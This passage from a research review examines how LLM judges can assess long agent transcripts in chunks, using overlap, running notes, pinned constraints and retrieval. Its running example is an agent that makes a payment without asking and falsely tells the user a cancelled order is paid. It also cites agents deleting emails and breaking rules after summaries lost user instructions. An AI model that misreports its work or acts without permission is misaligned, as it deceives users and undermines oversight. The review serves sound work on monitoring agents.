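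The runs were also only 3 to 20 steps long. At each of the first six steps, "five" and "all" give the judge the same text, so the difference between them must come from later steps. The result supports giving a judge a short lead-in, but it doesn't show that five steps would be enough in a run of several hundred, or that a judge can do without early steps that contain the user's limits.

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap between chunks of text given to language models, though the task wasn't judging. They split 128,000-token inputs into chunks, gave each chunk to a separate model call, and had a final call combine the answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, they compared no overlap with an overlap of 1,000 tokens.

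With 16,000-token chunks, overlap lowered the question-answering score from 0.63 to 0.54 and raised the summarization score from 0.24 to 0.25. With 4,000-token chunks, question answering fell from 0.55 to 0.53 and summarization from 0.23 to 0.19. With or without overlap, scores were almost perfect for looking up a stored value and very poor for identifying characters in dialogue. Xu and colleagues describe the changes as mixed and generally marginal, and warn that heavy overlap could give the final call conflicting information. The nine-point fall in question answering is larger than that description suggests, but they report no margin of error for it.

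### Evidence from search

Most other tests of overlap involve search systems, which store a document as chunks and retrieve the best matches for a question. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable benefit from overlaps of 10–20% when answering questions from Wikipedia. In *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), which used chemistry texts, search quality mostly fell as overlap grew. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used Indian government regulations, reports a benefit only from a small overlap. An overlap of 32 tokens beat both 0 and 64 at every chunk size, and with chunks of 256 tokens it raised the share of evidence found from about 87% to 90%.

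These results apply only partly to judges. Overlap creates near-duplicate chunks, which take up limited space in a search system's results that other chunks could use. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) found this problem with small chunks, where an overlap of 25 lines lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points because each chunk added less new content. With larger chunks, overlap made almost no difference. Repetition may do less harm when a judge reads every window, because duplicates don't displace other windows.

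The benefit at the boundaries should carry over better. *NitiBench* (2025), a benchmark for questions about Thai law, measured this benefit directly by counting the sections of law that no chunk contained in full. More overlap left fewer such sections. The δ + 1 rule predicts this effect, but the result shows only that the text is available, not that a judge will use it correctly.

Another weakness of overlap comparisons is that changing δ also moves the boundaries. In *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026), a study of searching long documents, chunks of 1,024 tokens scored 81.9 without overlap, 70.8 with an overlap of 256 and 80.8 with 512. Most of the dip came from one test, finding a hidden passkey, where the score fell from 90.0 to 46.7 and then rose to 94.0. The amount of overlap alone can't easily explain this swing, and boundary positions may have contributed. A test on judges should therefore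 try several starting offsets for each value of δ. Running time was more predictable, rising from 43 to 80 minutes with half-chunk overlap, close to the doubling that the formula gives.

### Overlap by topic

Neighbouring windows share steps that are close together in time. Steps can also be grouped by what they concern, which keeps related steps together even when they are far apart in the transcript. *When Does Overlap Help?* (Chen and Sun, 2026) presents OSU-Mem, a memory for agents that groups steps by the tool used, the subtask, similar wording, or an entity such as an account number. These groups can overlap because one step may belong to several of them. When the agent needs earlier evidence, the system selects promising groups and retrieves steps from them up to a token limit.

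The test of OSU-Mem used 328 queries about long histories, which were made by joining shorter tau-bench runs. The score was the share of queries for which the system found at least two of the relevant steps. Overall, OSU-Mem did about as well as an ordinary search over individual steps. It scored 17.9 percentage points higher than that search when some of the relevant steps shared a tool and some shared an entity, and 12.9 points lower when they shared neither.

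Those figures compare two complete systems, which differ in more than overlap. Chen and Sun also compared OSU-Mem with a version that allowed each step in only one group. Overlap raised the score by 8.9 points when the evidence shared both a tool and an entity, but there were only 56 such queries, so the gain could be due to chance. When the evidence shared neither, overlap lowered the score by a statistically significant 8.3 points. In a second test, built so that all the evidence shared tools and entities, overlapping groups scored 3.7 to 6.2 points higher at every token limit.

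The order in the booking example is a good candidate for such a group. A judge could read the call that creates it, the "unpaid" result, the cancellation and the false report together, even though 64 steps separate the first from the last. OSU-Mem takes its entities from the arguments of tool calls, so a judging system would also have to search results and messages for the order number. That search would miss the final report if it says only "your booking". The spending limit at step 3 is even harder to include, because the user set it before the order existed and it shares neither a tool nor an order number with the later steps.

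## How do notes pass from one judge call to the next?

Running notes can carry the booking's spending limit much further than overlap can, because each judge call writes down what later calls may need.

### One cycle

Suppose a program has cut a transcript into chunks c₁, c₂ and so on. Call k receives the chunk cₖ, the previous call's notes nₖ₋₁, and any pinned text p. It returns its findings Fₖ and new notes nₖ:

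(Fₖ, nₖ) = J(p, nₖ₋₁, cₖ)

J is the judge model with its prompt, and n₀ is empty. STITCH has almost the same formula, but without pinned text.

In the second call on the booking, the judge receives steps 21–40, the notes on steps 1–20, and the pinned limit from step 3 in the user's own words. It checks each step against the rubric, the notes and that limit. The chunk ends at step 40, the tool call that creates the order, so the judge reports no violation and writes in the notes that step 40 is waiting for a result. The program saves the findings, checks that every step number in the notes exists, and sends the notes to the third call. Its chunk opens with "unpaid", and the judge can tell from the notes what that refers to. Notes can therefore repair a bad cut, but cutting at a safe point is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the judge writes.

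The calls have to run in order because each one uses the previous call's output. If a call takes 20 seconds, six chained calls take two minutes, while six independent calls can run at the same time and finish in 20 seconds. Corrections also require more calls, because rerunning the second call means rerunning all the later ones.

Some of the work can still run in parallel. A team can process many transcripts at once, and several judges can share one set of notes. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) describes a panel with up to six judge roles that monitors a coding agent turn by turn. The judges share rolling summaries, so they don't each have to reread the whole run at every turn. Alternatively, one model can write all the notes in order, and then judges can work on the chunks in parallel, each with the notes up to that point. This is faster if writing notes is quicker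 than judging, but it requires reading every chunk twice.

### Summary, log or record

The simplest notes are a free-text summary that each call rewrites and that stays short however long the run is. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), an archived recipe for managing an agent's history, includes a prompt for summaries of at most 200 words, with fixed headings for items such as identifiers, steps tried and current status. The model must list events in time order and mark uncertain facts "UNVERIFIED". When newer information replaces older information, the model must note the change and leave out the old details unless they are critical. OpenAI warns that summaries can lose subtle constraints and that one wrong fact can distort what the agent does later.

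Notes that leave out old details suit an agent, which mainly needs the current state, but a judge also needs the history. If the notes record only that the order is cancelled, a later judge call can't determine whether the agent paid for it first, and therefore whether the agent should have asked the user.

An append-only log preserves that history, because each call adds entries and none edits the old ones. *Traj-CoA* (2025), a chain of model calls that reads patient records to predict lung cancer, keeps such a log alongside a rewritten summary. Its developers added the log after finding that the summary alone could lose important early events. They deliberately had the calls log a broad range of events, because a single chunk doesn't show which ones will matter later. The final call reads the whole log, but the earlier ones receive only its last ten entries, mainly to avoid duplicates.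 Under that rule, calls before the final one would no longer see the booking's spending limit after ten more entries. A log also has no single current value for each item, so a judge that reads "unpaid" at step 41 and "cancelled" at step 88 has to work out the order's current status.

A structured record has fixed fields, and each entry cites the steps that support it. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version for customer-service agents. A program copies the results of successful lookups into fixed places in a ledger, such as the entry for a particular order. Failed calls don't change the ledger, and neither do the results of calls that change data, so after changing an order, the agent has to look it up again before the ledger shows the new state.

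In the booking, "unpaid" comes from a call that creates an order, so this rule would leave it out unless the agent looked up the order afterwards. The judge can't request that lookup because the run is finished. A judging system should record such results and label them as not yet confirmed by a lookup.

Most of the tests by Uddin and colleagues combined the ledger with a gate that blocked forbidden actions, so they can't isolate the ledger's effect. In the telehealth test, which had no gate, the ledger raised success rates from 15% to 25% for Kimi-K2.5, from 20% to 27.5% for GLM-5 and from 18.8% to 28.8% for MiniMax M2.5, but on only 20 tasks. In the telecom test, where the simulated user could also change shared data, success rates fell by 4 to 14 percentage points for the same models. The ledger may have gone out of date when the user acted, though the gate could also have contributed.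 A judge's record could also go out of date if something outside the agent's tool calls changes an order.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, tested giving judges a structured record. Their system derives rules from the tool descriptions, any available policy and the run so far, then checks each step against these rules and logs violations with a step number and evidence. A judge reads this log with the full transcript and may overrule it. On 39 failed tau-bench runs, the log raised the rate at which the judge named the exact decisive step from 29.9% to 42.7%. The gain was 9.6 points on one of the other three collections and 1.5 on the remaining two.

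These judges still had the whole transcript, and the tau-bench runs averaged only about 4,900 tokens. The gain supports using a step-numbered record as a guide to the evidence, but doesn't show that a record can replace earlier chunks. A record can also mislead the judge. In one run that Barke and colleagues examined, the log highlighted a blocked response at step 51 and the judge blamed that, but the run had gone wrong earlier, when the agent assumed it had downloaded a PDF.

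Judges can also differ in how they read and update their notes. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reviews judges that gather and check evidence before deciding. Their memory may hold the working state of the current evaluation, artifacts such as document pages, or lessons from earlier cases. Some systems put all of it in the next prompt, while others shorten it first or retrieve only the item they need. Systems may update the memory after every step, when it grows too long, or when a case provides a lesson worth keeping.

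Running notes hold working state, go whole into the next prompt and change after every chunk. If they include step numbers, a later call can also retrieve the original text of a given step, such as step 41. You et al. find that most of these judges keep only a short record within one run. They also warn that memory can preserve mistakes, and cite one system whose own tests suggested that memory helped little and might spread errors.

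### The record for the booking

Suppose the order in the booking is number 7731 and the result at step 89 confirms that it was cancelled. With 20-step chunks, the record would change as follows.

| Field | After step 20 | After step 60 | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | "Spend at most 500 yuan and ask before paying" (user, step 3) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Open obligations | Get permission before any payment (step 3) | Get permission before paying for order 7731 (steps 3, 41) | Get permission before any payment (step 3); tell the user about the cancellation (step 89) |
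| Tool state | No orders or payments in steps 1–20 | Order 7731 created (step 40), unpaid (step 41); no payments in steps 1–60 | Order 7731 created (step 40), unpaid (step 41), cancelled (steps 88–89); no payments in steps 1–100 |
| Findings so far | None | None | None |

The last call receives steps 101–120 and the record as it stood after step 100. At step 104, the agent tells the user that the order is paid and active. The record shows that the order was cancelled at steps 88–89 and that there was no payment up to step 100. Steps 101–103 contain neither a payment nor a new order, so both claims are false. Even if the agent says only "your booking", the judge can tell which order it means because the record contains just one.

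The finding should cite steps 41, 88, 89 and 104 so that a program can send the original text of those steps to another judge call for confirmation. If an earlier call misread the cancellation, that call may catch the mistake.

"No payments" is harder to support than "cancelled", because no single step proves it. The entry has to cite a range of steps, and every judge call has to extend that range. A program can help by searching the transcript for uses of payment tools. Someone also has to decide in advance that the record should cover payments. If the agent had lied about something the fields don't cover, such as a seat reservation, the earlier judge calls might have recorded nothing useful.

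*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, has a category for this kind of false report. It covers cases where the agent's account or use of the current state conflicts with what the tools returned, such as telling a user that an email was sent after the tool rejected the address. It also covers treating an unknown result as a success. A judge's record therefore needs to allow "unknown" as a value. If the cancellation call had timed out, neither "active" nor "cancelled" would be justified.

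### What the notes should leave out

The agent's statements don't belong in the tool-state field. If a judge call copied "paid" there from the message at step 104, every later call would start from the false claim. The notes can record the statement separately from the tool results, as something the agent told the user. One version of the judge prompt in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) includes a similar rule: "Judge from what happened, not from any account of it."

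Web pages and other tool results may also contain text written to manipulate an AI system. If a note repeats such text without its source, later judges could read it as an instruction. The record should therefore include who set each constraint, as in the entry for step 3.

Passing on earlier verdicts is also risky. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a random previous score that was always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in this condition, with drops of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for other kinds of text.

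They then had GPT-4.1 classify 441 marketing messages that people had already labelled. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. For the other messages, they put a deliberately wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without that label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them.

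The prompts with a previous score or label also contained the attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict. The judge was also reassessing the same item, whereas a judge with running notes reads new evidence, such as steps 21–40 after an earlier call has scored steps 1–20. Serious misconduct in one chunk can be a good reason to examine the next more closely, but the later judge can't tell from a bare score of 2 out of 5 what happened or whether the earlier judge was right.

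Telling a judge to ignore the earlier verdict doesn't reliably work. In the message task, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy, but in a scoring test on one summary, the score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. When the judge was asked to reason step by step, the score fell by 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant scores and labels where possible. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agent runs, the judge evaluating a step receives the information the agent had at that point but none of the earlier judgments.

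A team may want scores on different chunks to use the same scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds a scored example to the prompt to keep scores on a common scale, and uses the same example for all four answers to a question. A team could likewise include one fixed example in every call to a chunked judge, which would give all the chunks the same reference point. Passing on the latest score instead would change the reference point each time.

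Facts and judgments can go into separate outputs. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) has a useful prompt for the factual part. It asks the model to describe what is visible on a phone screen and the direct effect of the agent's action, without guessing missing information or adding details to make the action fit the task. In the booking example, "order 7731 was unpaid at step 41" would go to the next call, while "the agent handled payment badly" would go to a file that only the final call or a program reads.

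The "findings so far" field should state the rubric item, the observed conflict and the supporting steps, and leave out scores and comments on the agent's character. Later calls need some findings to mark a mistake as corrected or avoid reporting it twice. Even a checklist of satisfied items, such as VitaBench's, carries judgments forward, so the judge should be able to reopen an item when new evidence contradicts the earlier judgment.

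### Many short chunks or a few long ones?

Shorter chunks give each call less to read but require more handovers. *Traj-CoA* tested this trade-off on the records of 300 patients, 28 of whom received a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The system could use up to 80,000 tokens of each record. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer receives a higher risk rating than one without, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

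| Chunk size (tokens) | Maximum number of chunks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 0.724 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 0.733 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 0.765 |
| 16,000 | 5 | 0.754 |

Prediction was best with chunks of 8,000 tokens. The authors think smaller chunks require so many rewrites of the summary that early details disappear, while the model may miss details in larger ones.

The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. When the authors repeated a similar setup with five random seeds, the score had a standard deviation of 0.019. The gap between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens is 0.011, so it could easily be chance. The gap between 8,000 and 2,000 is 0.041, which is less likely to be chance, though 28 cancer cases are a small sample. The final call also had the log of earlier events, so a detail missing from the summary wasn't necessarily lost.

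Anchoring could also have contributed, because each call passed a risk level (low, moderate or high) and its reasoning to the next call, which updated the risk level. This could happen up to 39 times with 2,000-token chunks, compared with four times with 16,000-token chunks. The experiment changed the number of summary rewrites and carried verdicts together, so it can't separate their effects.

Predicting cancer also differs from judging a transcript. Risk factors such as smoking or chronic lung disease may appear many times in a medical record, while a user may state a spending limit only once. A slightly wrong risk rating may barely change how patients rank, but losing the word "cancelled" can reverse a verdict. The test also used MedGemma-27B, a medical model much smaller than the leading general models, and those larger models may handle longer chunks better. These differences are good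 reasons for a team building a judge to test several chunk sizes on its own transcripts before adopting 8,000 tokens.

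## Which facts do running notes lose?

Each time a judge call rewrites the running notes, it can drop a fact that later calls will need.

### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

Suppose each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, independently of earlier rewrites. The fact then survives r rewrites with probability 0.95ʳ. The booking's eight overlapping windows have seven handovers, so a fact from the first window reaches the last call about 70% of the time. This becomes 77% with the five handovers between separate chunks, and 28% with the 25 handovers that an overlap of 16 requires. To give the fact a 95% chance of surviving seven rewrites, each rewrite would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.993.

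Early facts are most at risk because they pass through the most versions of the notes. With six separate chunks, the spending limit at step 3 goes through five handovers before the last call and has a 77% chance of surviving them. "Unpaid" at step 41 goes through three and has an 86% chance, and the cancellation at step 88 goes through one and has a 95% chance. If the verdict needs all three facts and each is lost independently, there is a 63% chance that all three reach the last call.

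A rate of 0.95 is realistic for some systems. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that analyse data, and in one setup most models kept 92–100% of their computed values after every rewrite of their working memory. At 92%, a fact would have a 56% chance of surviving seven rewrites.

Real losses aren't independent, however. Some facts are easier to drop than others, so those that survive the first rewrite may be more likely to survive the next. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, found a pattern like this with ten software-development conversations and 1,146 questions about them. A model that read the full conversation answered 90.1% correctly. They then replaced the conversation with a summary about a sixth as long, added about 60,000 tokens of new work, and repeated the process twice. Accuracy fell to 43.2% after the first cycle,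 then only to 36.8% by the third. The model could answer 11.8% of the questions without any of the conversation, so some of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses.

Later rounds of compaction can also lose a larger share of the facts than the first round does. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, stating each one once. On average, 91% survived one compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have survived all three. Total compression rose from 9-fold to 31-fold over the three rounds, so the later summaries had less room for each original fact.

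A team that tested only one rewrite would therefore have been too pessimistic about later rounds in the first experiment and too optimistic in the second. A test should include as many rewrites as the judge will make in use.

### What agents' summaries leave out

Most of the evidence comes from agents that compact their own history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied side constraints, which are user instructions about how to carry out a task. They apply until the user changes or withdraws them, or the situation they cover ends.

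In one experiment, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues built 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. They added each of 15 constraints to the first user message of every history, which gave 750 cases per setting for each compaction method. GPT-5.4 checked whether the compacted text still contained the constraint. A human annotator reached the same verdict on all 50 summaries in a sample.

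On average, the methods kept 17% of the constraints. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%. Most methods kept constraints near the end of the history more often than those at the start, though not in the tool-use setting. Describing a constraint as important also helped. With gpt-oss-120b in the tool-use setting, this raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% under one summary prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% under another.

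An agent can lose instructions like these without a visible effect on its score. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three long benchmarks: replicating research papers, rebuilding existing programs, and training small language models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 caused many more compactions but made no measurable difference to task scores. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating research papers with early compaction, compared with about 0.60 with later compaction.

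Agents in the program-rebuilding benchmark had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

Some of this increase may come from a changing mix of models, because the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

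Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction.

| Kind of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All constraints | 19% |

Instructions on how to work and what to leave alone were about six times as likely to disappear as feature requirements. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because a summary focuses on what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. The agent can also recover many feature requirements by rereading its own files, while an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may appear only in the conversation.

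Overall retention was 81% in the real sessions, compared with the 17% that Wang and colleagues report. The two studies used different models and different kinds of history. Wang and colleagues added the same 15 constraints to all of their artificial histories, whatever the subject, and many of those histories joined separate conversations on similar topics. A summary may drop such a constraint more easily than one that arose from the work itself. But when Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%, so artificial histories can't explain the whole difference.

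Shorter summaries are also more likely to lose a rule. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by unrelated work. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The 200-word limit in OpenAI's recipe falls within this range.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. How often agents broke the rule depended mostly on which model wrote the summary. They broke it in 7–13% of cases with summaries by GLM-5.1 and in 33–93% with summaries by a DeepSeek or Claude model. Each combination had only 15 cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that teams should test a model's note-writing separately from its judging.

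### What carries over to judges

An agent writes a summary to help it continue a task, while a judge writes notes to help later calls assess one. A judge's prompt can therefore tell it to record every constraint, including those that no longer affect the agent's next action. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in its summary. A judge may have less reason to omit the rule because it is writing about another system's conduct.

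Summaries still lose constraints when the prompt asks for them. Pi's summary format, which was used for the 38.3% result with gpt-oss-120b, has a heading for constraints and preferences. In the chat setting, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every user constraint that should govern later responses. Retention improved but stayed below 40%.

Those summaries each covered about 100,000 tokens, and a judge's chunks may be much shorter. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. Shorter chunks could therefore help each call record more, but they also require more handovers, which could cancel the gain. Ten chunks of 10,000 tokens need nine handovers. If a constraint has a 90% chance of being kept at each handover, one from the first chunk would reach the last call only 39% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because copying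 a constraint already in the notes should be easier than finding it in a conversation.

Tool state missing from the notes is harder for a judge to recover than for an agent. An agent that forgets which files it changed can look at them again, but a judge call that receives only notes and a chunk can't check whether an order is still open unless the system lets it retrieve earlier steps.

The harm from losing a rule also depends on whether the judge would apply it anyway. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models often follow without being told. A judge with incomplete notes would probably still flag an agent for reading out a customer's social security number, but if the notes had lost a rule that purchases need the user's permission, it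 would have no reason to flag a purchase made without it.

No published study appears to have counted the facts that a transcript judge loses each time it rewrites its notes. The cancer-prediction results from *Traj-CoA* are consistent with such losses but don't measure them. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* lists the system whose memory seemed to help little as an example of storing artifacts for later lookup, so that system provides little evidence about notes that are rewritten at every call.

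In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a model read a long document in chunks and had to remember twelve facts spread through it. When it periodically replaced its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst when it rewrote the summary most often. When the system kept the original chunks and retrieved the relevant one for each question, recall was about 95%. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a leading model would probably lose fewer facts, but the experiment shows that retrieval can recover facts that a summary has dropped.

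### Protecting constraints from rewriting

A judging system can protect facts by copying them unchanged, listing them separately, or giving later calls access to the original text. Suppose that in the booking example, the user makes the opening request at step 1, still sets the spending limit at step 3, and raises it to 800 yuan at step 70. The last judge call would have the following information.

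| Method | 500-yuan limit (step 3) | 800-yuan limit (step 70) | Cancellation (step 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the first user message | No | No | No |
| Pin every user message | Yes | Yes | No |
| List constraints from user messages | If the extractor recognises it | If the extractor recognises it | No |
| Keep quotations and step numbers in the notes | If every rewrite keeps the entry | If every rewrite keeps the entry | If every rewrite keeps the entry |
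| Search the original transcript | If the search finds it | If the search finds it | If the search finds it |

Pinning is the most reliable way to keep text that someone has already identified as important. Chen's pinned rules took up only about 47 tokens, and when a program put them back after every compaction, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main tests. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation worked equally well, but only because the rule was always near the start.

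In real conversations, the user may add, change or withdraw constraints at any point. Pinning only the first message would leave out the spending limit from step 3. If that limit were pinned too, the judge still wouldn't know that the user had raised it, so it would wrongly flag the agent for paying 700 yuan with permission at step 80.

Pinning every user message avoids this problem and needs no model to decide what counts as a constraint. How much space the pinned messages take up depends on the kind of transcript. The 100,000-token histories used by Wang and colleagues contained one user message in the web-research setting, an average of nine in the tool-use setting, and an average of 257 in the chat setting. Pinning them all is therefore practical for many agent runs, unless users paste in long documents, but in an ordinary chat it could fill much of the judge's input.

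A separate list of constraints is shorter. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any constraints to a list that the summariser couldn't change. The list contained the test constraint in 90.3% of chat cases, 93.7% of tool-use cases and 95.1% of research cases. Qwen took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

They also tested whether a model would follow the constraints on the list by having it choose between two actions, only one of which respected the constraint. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than chance, and 93.4–96.3% of the time with the list added.

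These scores measure how often the list contained the right constraint, but not how many unnecessary entries it had. The extractor only adds entries, so it would list both the 500-yuan and 800-yuan limits. A list for a judge should give the step where each constraint begins and, if the user later changes or withdraws it, the step where it ends. A program can build this list before judging starts because the run is already finished. The judge must apply the limit in force at each step. A payment of 700 yuan at step 50 is a violation, even though the user raised the limit at step 70.

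Running notes can also lose the limits of a permission. If the user says "yes, pay for this one", that permits one payment and leaves the rule about asking first in place. A model could easily record it as withdrawing the rule, so each entry should include the user's exact words.

An extractor that reads only user messages will also miss rules from other sources, such as the developer's system message or a company policy that the agent looked up with a tool. If those rules apply to the agent, the system should pin them or run the extractor on them too. The extractor will capture tool state only if it also reads tool results and its list has fields for them.

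### Quotations and the original text

A note can also change a constraint's meaning without dropping it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for type hints "everywhere" in a program. Summarizing this as "prefers type hints" turns a rule for the whole program into a general preference. In a judge's notes, "ask before paying" could similarly become "the user is careful about spending".

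Quotations prevent this kind of drift if a program checks them. When Wang and colleagues collected constraints from GitHub issues, a script rejected any extracted text that didn't appear word for word in the source, and the model had to try again. A judging system can apply the same check to each quotation in the notes, using its step number to find the source.

Quotations and step numbers don't help if no call recorded the fact. An's main experiment shows how common such omissions can be. A question-answering system searched long conversations stored either as original text in 512-character chunks or as facts extracted by GPT-4o-mini, each with a supporting quotation. Both versions used the same search method and the same model to answer the questions.

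On 699 questions, the system answered 43.9% correctly using original chunks and 28.0% using extracted facts. In 17 of the 58 failures that An could diagnose, none of the extracted facts contained the information needed to answer the question. In another 23, the information appeared only in a field of surrounding text, not in the facts themselves.

The chunks overlapped by 100 characters, which could have given them an advantage. Without overlap, they still scored 42.8%, so overlap explains little of the gap. The chunks also made the prompt longer, because the system retrieved 15 items in both versions, which came to 2,127 tokens of chunks but 1,191 of extracted facts. Retrieving up to 60 facts within a 2,000-token limit raised the facts' score to 29.2% and left a gap of 14.7 points.

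Extraction did better in a separate test, where An planted facts that matched the extractor's categories and asked questions that combined several of them. The version with extracted facts passed 81% of those questions, while the chunk versions passed about 25%. This supports giving a judge fixed fields for information the rubric is certain to need, such as payments and permissions, and keeping the original transcript for everything else. Storing both extracted facts and chunks did not detectably reduce accuracy in the main experiment, where the combined version scored 42.5%.

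The comparison involved answering questions about chats, so the size of the gap may be different for agent transcripts. A judge also has to know what to search for. Rubric items can provide some search terms, but there is no obvious query for a problem nobody anticipated.

Searching works poorly when the correct answer is that something never happened. On 446 questions that the conversations didn't answer, the system declined to answer 6.5% of the time with original chunks and 15.0% with extracted facts. According to An, the search finds related text and the model treats it as the answer. A judge searching for permission to pay could similarly mistake a user's question about the price for permission.

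## What does research on long-document summaries show about chunking?

In some studies, models summarise books or court rulings in pieces, which resembles writing running notes. Other studies check finished summaries against long sources in pieces, which is closer to judging. Neither kind of study uses agent transcripts.

### Summarising a long text in pieces

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of summarising books too long for a model's context window. In incremental updating, the model summarises the first chunk, then revises that summary after reading each later chunk, compressing it if it grows too long. A judge's running notes work in much the same way. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises every chunk separately, then combines neighbouring summaries in layers until one summary covers the whole book.

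Hierarchical merging rewrites early facts fewer times than running notes do. If the model merges the booking's six chunks in pairs, six summaries become three, then two, then one. By the start of the final merge, the model has written down the spending limit from step 3 three times, compared with five handovers for running notes. If each rewrite keeps the limit with probability 0.95, the limit has an 86% chance of surviving to that point, compared with 77% for running notes.

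The difference grows with the number of pieces. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) calculates it for passages retrieved by a search system. Merging 64 passages into one, a pair at a time, can rewrite a single passage up to 63 times. Merging all the pairs in a layer at once takes six layers, so no passage is rewritten more than six times.

In hierarchical merging, however, the model summarises each chunk without seeing what came before. In the booking example, nothing in steps 101–120 casts doubt on the agent's report, so the summary might say only that the agent confirmed the booking. The first merge would combine it with the summary of steps 81–100, which contain the cancellation, but the model could notice the contradiction only if both summaries mentioned the order's status. With running notes, the last judge call reads the false report in the agent's own words and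 relies on the notes only for the cancellation.

Chang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 recently published books, which averaged 190,000 tokens. Annotators marked 840 confusing passages in GPT-4's incremental summaries and 353 in its merged ones. For further comparisons, GPT-4 checked summaries for eight kinds of coherence error, such as unexplained characters and sudden jumps in time, and the score was the percentage of sentences without any.

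| Model and chunk size | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 82.5 | 89.1 |
| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 78.6 | 91.1 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.9 | 90.3 |

Larger chunks removed the disadvantage of incremental updating for Claude 2 but made little difference to merging. An average book splits into 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so with the larger chunks the model revises its summary twice instead of 92 times. These models date from 2023, and current ones may handle many revisions better.

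A coherent summary can still leave out what a judge needs. The annotators and GPT-4 read only the summaries, not the books, so their scores measure clarity rather than accuracy. When Claude 2 summarized one family saga using 88,000-token chunks, it concentrated on the end and left out important events from the beginning or middle, including the whole story of the first generation. A judge whose notes had similar gaps could miss the spending limit even if the notes read well.

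The annotators also compared GPT-4's incremental and merged summaries in pairs. They preferred the incremental summary for level of detail in 83% of pairs and the merged one in 11%. They preferred the merged summary for structure (59% to 35%) and overall (54% to 44%). Detail probably matters more than structure in a judge's notes, so the result for detail is a point in favour of incremental updating.

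*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested content more directly. Each summary of up to 300 tokens focused on one aspect of a book, such as mystery or romance, and a model used it to answer questions about that aspect. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the reference answers.

| Length of book | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating | Searching the original text |
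|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 words | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
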